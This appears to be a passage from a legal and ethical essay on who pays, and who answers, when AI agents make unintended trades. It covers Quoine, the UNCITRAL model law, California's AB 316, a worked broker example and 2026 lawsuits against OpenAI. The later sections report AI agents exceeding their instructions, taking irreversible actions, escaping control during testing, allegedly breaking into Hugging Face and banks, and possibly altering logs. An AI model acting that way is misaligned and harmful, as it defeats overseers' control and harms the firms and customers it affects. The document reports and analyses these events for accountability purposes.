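The majority's test is difficult to apply to an AI agent. If an agent chooses its own fallback price, no programmer has thought about a price like 10 bitcoin. The developer trained the model, the deployer wrote its instructions and the user set the goal, and none of them may have considered an empty market. The trial judge in *Quoine* expressly left open the case of a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. An agent might also write in its log, "This buyer has made a mistake, so I should sell quickly." When a human employee knows about such a mistake, the law often treats the employer as knowing too,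 but it is unsettled whether a court would do the same for software. If it wouldn't, a firm could profit from other people's mistakes by ensuring that only its agent noticed them.

### Two newer rules

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes each action to the person who used the system to carry it out, so a company can't disown its agent's purchases by saying that the agent made them.

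The model law also bars a party from relying on an automated action if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected its own system to take it, and the first party knew or should have known this. In *Quoine*, the buyers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. A court applying this rule would look at the circumstances to decide whether B2C2 "should have known", without focusing on the programmer as the majority did. That seems closer to Mance's dissent. Quoine might still have lost, because it had promised in its own terms not to reverse trades.

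California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Courts elsewhere have reached similar results without a statute. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

AB 316 removes one defense, but the plaintiff must still prove her case. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame. With three companies involved, those defenses may matter more than the one the law removed.

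### Who should pay for one unintended trade?

Suppose an online broker offers its customers an agent built on a rented model. A customer types "put 5,000 into Alder", meaning £5,000. The agent instead buys 5,000 shares at £12 each, spending £60,000, which is most of her savings. By the time she notices, the price has fallen 10%, and she has lost £5,500 on the £55,000 she never meant to invest.

The sellers received a normal price and could not have known about the mistake, so the trade stands. The parties who might answer for the mistake are the developer, who had warned that the model sometimes confuses amounts with quantities; the broker, which deployed the agent; and the customer, who could have typed a pound sign. The table compares four rules in two cases. In the middle column, the broker had no confirmation step for unusually large orders. In the last column, it had one, but a rare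 fault bypassed it despite thorough testing.

| Rule | The broker left out a cheap check | Nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The broker pays most or all of the £5,500, if she can prove carelessness | She bears the whole loss |
| Strict liability for the deployer | The broker pays £5,500 | The broker pays £5,500 |
| Fixed shares of 70%, 20% and 10% | Broker £3,850, developer £1,100, customer £550 | The same |
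| A named individual | The broker's manager must explain, and may face a penalty | The manager must explain, and she gets no money |

Liability for careless harm usually depends on fault. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If a confirmation step would cost the broker £40,000 a year and prevent 25 such losses, totalling £137,500, leaving it out is careless. This is hard for the customer to prove, because the broker has the logs and she has only a screenshot. A court might also reduce her award because her instruction was ambiguous. If nobody was careless, she gets nothing, even though the broker chose to offer the agent and earned money from it.

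Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove that the broker was careless. The broker can spread the £137,500 over 100,000 customers at £1.38 each, and has a reason to look for better precautions than a court would demand. Similarly, British banks generally have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, without the customer having to prove carelessness. Blycha and colleagues object that strict liability could discourage the use of agents if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. That problem is serious for an agent that could lose £50 million, but less so if the broker caps each order. Customers might also abuse the rule by rejecting only the trades that lose money. If Alder had risen 10%, she could have kept the shares and said nothing. A short deadline for rejecting a trade would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

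Making the developer strictly liable would push it to improve the model for everyone, but the developer can't see the trade or add a confirmation step. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of carelessness. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a customer whose loss is purely financial.

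All three contributed to the loss, but splitting it fairly is difficult. Fixed shares ignore what each party did, and working out the right shares could easily cost more than £5,500 in legal fees. A vendor's role can also be unclear. Blycha and colleagues mention a 2024 US ruling that let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screens applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The customer shouldn't have to settle such questions before she gets paid.

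The last rule is mostly useful for getting an explanation. A manager can't personally refund 25 customers a year, and may end up as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for what the firm failed to build. To avoid this, regulators under Britain's senior managers regime consider what steps the manager took. Prosecutors and plaintiffs sometimes pursue people above the manager. The Florida Attorney General's Office says the state's lawsuit about ChatGPT alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disregarded warnings from experts. That case concerns a chatbot's effects on users and hasn't settled how far a chief executive is responsible for an agent's trade.

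When an agent harms retail customers, the deployer should probably compensate them, whether or not it was careless, and then recover part of the money from the developer if their contract or the facts allow it. A named manager at the deployer should also have to explain what happened. Professional firms can bargain over these risks, so contracts and fault-based liability may be enough between them.

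### The responsibility gap

Deciding who pays doesn't settle whether anyone is morally responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they control and can foresee. If a machine learns to behave in ways that its maker and its user could neither predict nor prevent, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

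The gap is narrower than it looks because, as Blycha and colleagues note, the law requires people to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. By late 2026, there were published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. A firm that deploys an agent can therefore foresee that it may sometimes buy the wrong amount, even if it can't foresee a specific error such as "5,000 into Alder". It can limit the size of orders to reduce that risk. The firm accepted the risk of unpredictable behavior when it deployed the agent, so unpredictability is a poor excuse.

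For the remaining cases, in which the firm took every reasonable precaution, Baum and colleagues (discussed earlier) propose *strict moral answerability*, under which the person who set the agent's rules in advance owes an answer for what it did, regardless of fault. Their reason is that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

A dog's owner is in a similar position. If a gentle, well-trained dog suddenly bites a visitor, the owner may not deserve blame but still owes the visitor an explanation of why the dog was loose and what will change. Baum and colleagues call this kind of responsibility relational, because a person owes the answer to someone, and rationalistic, because the answer consists of reasons. It differs from strict liability, which is about compensation, and from Bovens's accountability, which includes possible consequences.

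For the Alder trade, the broker's manager would have to tell the customer why the firm let an agent spend £60,000 on the basis of one message, what the firm knew about the model's confusion, and what it has since changed. She couldn't just say "the model did it". She would need logs to answer truthfully, so a firm that keeps none leaves her unable to meet this obligation.

One objection is moral luck. Two managers might write identical rules, but only the one whose agent happened to fail would have to answer for them. Baum and colleagues accept that this objection needs a response. The difference in treatment is less troubling if the unlucky manager has to give an explanation than if they are blamed or fined, and a firm could treat the two more equally by asking both for their reasons before anything goes wrong.

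The other worry is that a company could produce a well-written apology after every loss and change nothing. Answerability therefore can't replace compensation. It is useful when nobody was at fault and the law would otherwise let everyone stay silent. It also doesn't apply to a manager who never had the opportunity to take precautions.

### The cases of 2026

US states have begun to sue over agent incidents, but no court has ruled on one yet. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states its facts "based on information and belief", which means the state expects to prove them but hasn't yet.

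The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, which would breach a law against unfair competition, and that its testing is a public nuisance. These claims avoid much of the problem in *Quoine* because they concern what the company itself told the public and how it ran its tests. The court may therefore not have to decide what the agents knew or whose knowledge that was.

California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations.

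OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own figure that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Whether OpenAI deceived anyone or should have foreseen the attack is in dispute. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

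In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI said the attack showed that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That may well be true, but it wouldn't be a defence under AB 316 if the court finds that the statute applies to a suit brought by the state. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

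Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She didn't name the other companies or the banks. Such an investigation doesn't necessarily lead to charges, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV. The investigation is separate from Mayes's consumer suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT and children (KJZZ, *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms*, 2026).

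Head Topics' *U.S. Banks Tighten AI Agent Security Following OpenAI Outages*, an aggregator's summary that relies on unnamed sources, says that such incidents had not affected any banks. It also says that banks now record whether a person approved an agent's action, and keep those records where agents can't reach them. Prosecutors may need such records, because most serious crimes require proof of what somebody intended, knew or recklessly ignored. A criminal case would therefore again raise the question of whose state of mind counts.

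The California case includes a dispute that good logs could resolve. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's August report, its staff matched stolen credentials on 20 July and then told Hugging Face. The times of the original alerts and emails should show which company told the other, if the court gets to see them and the agents couldn't alter them. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.
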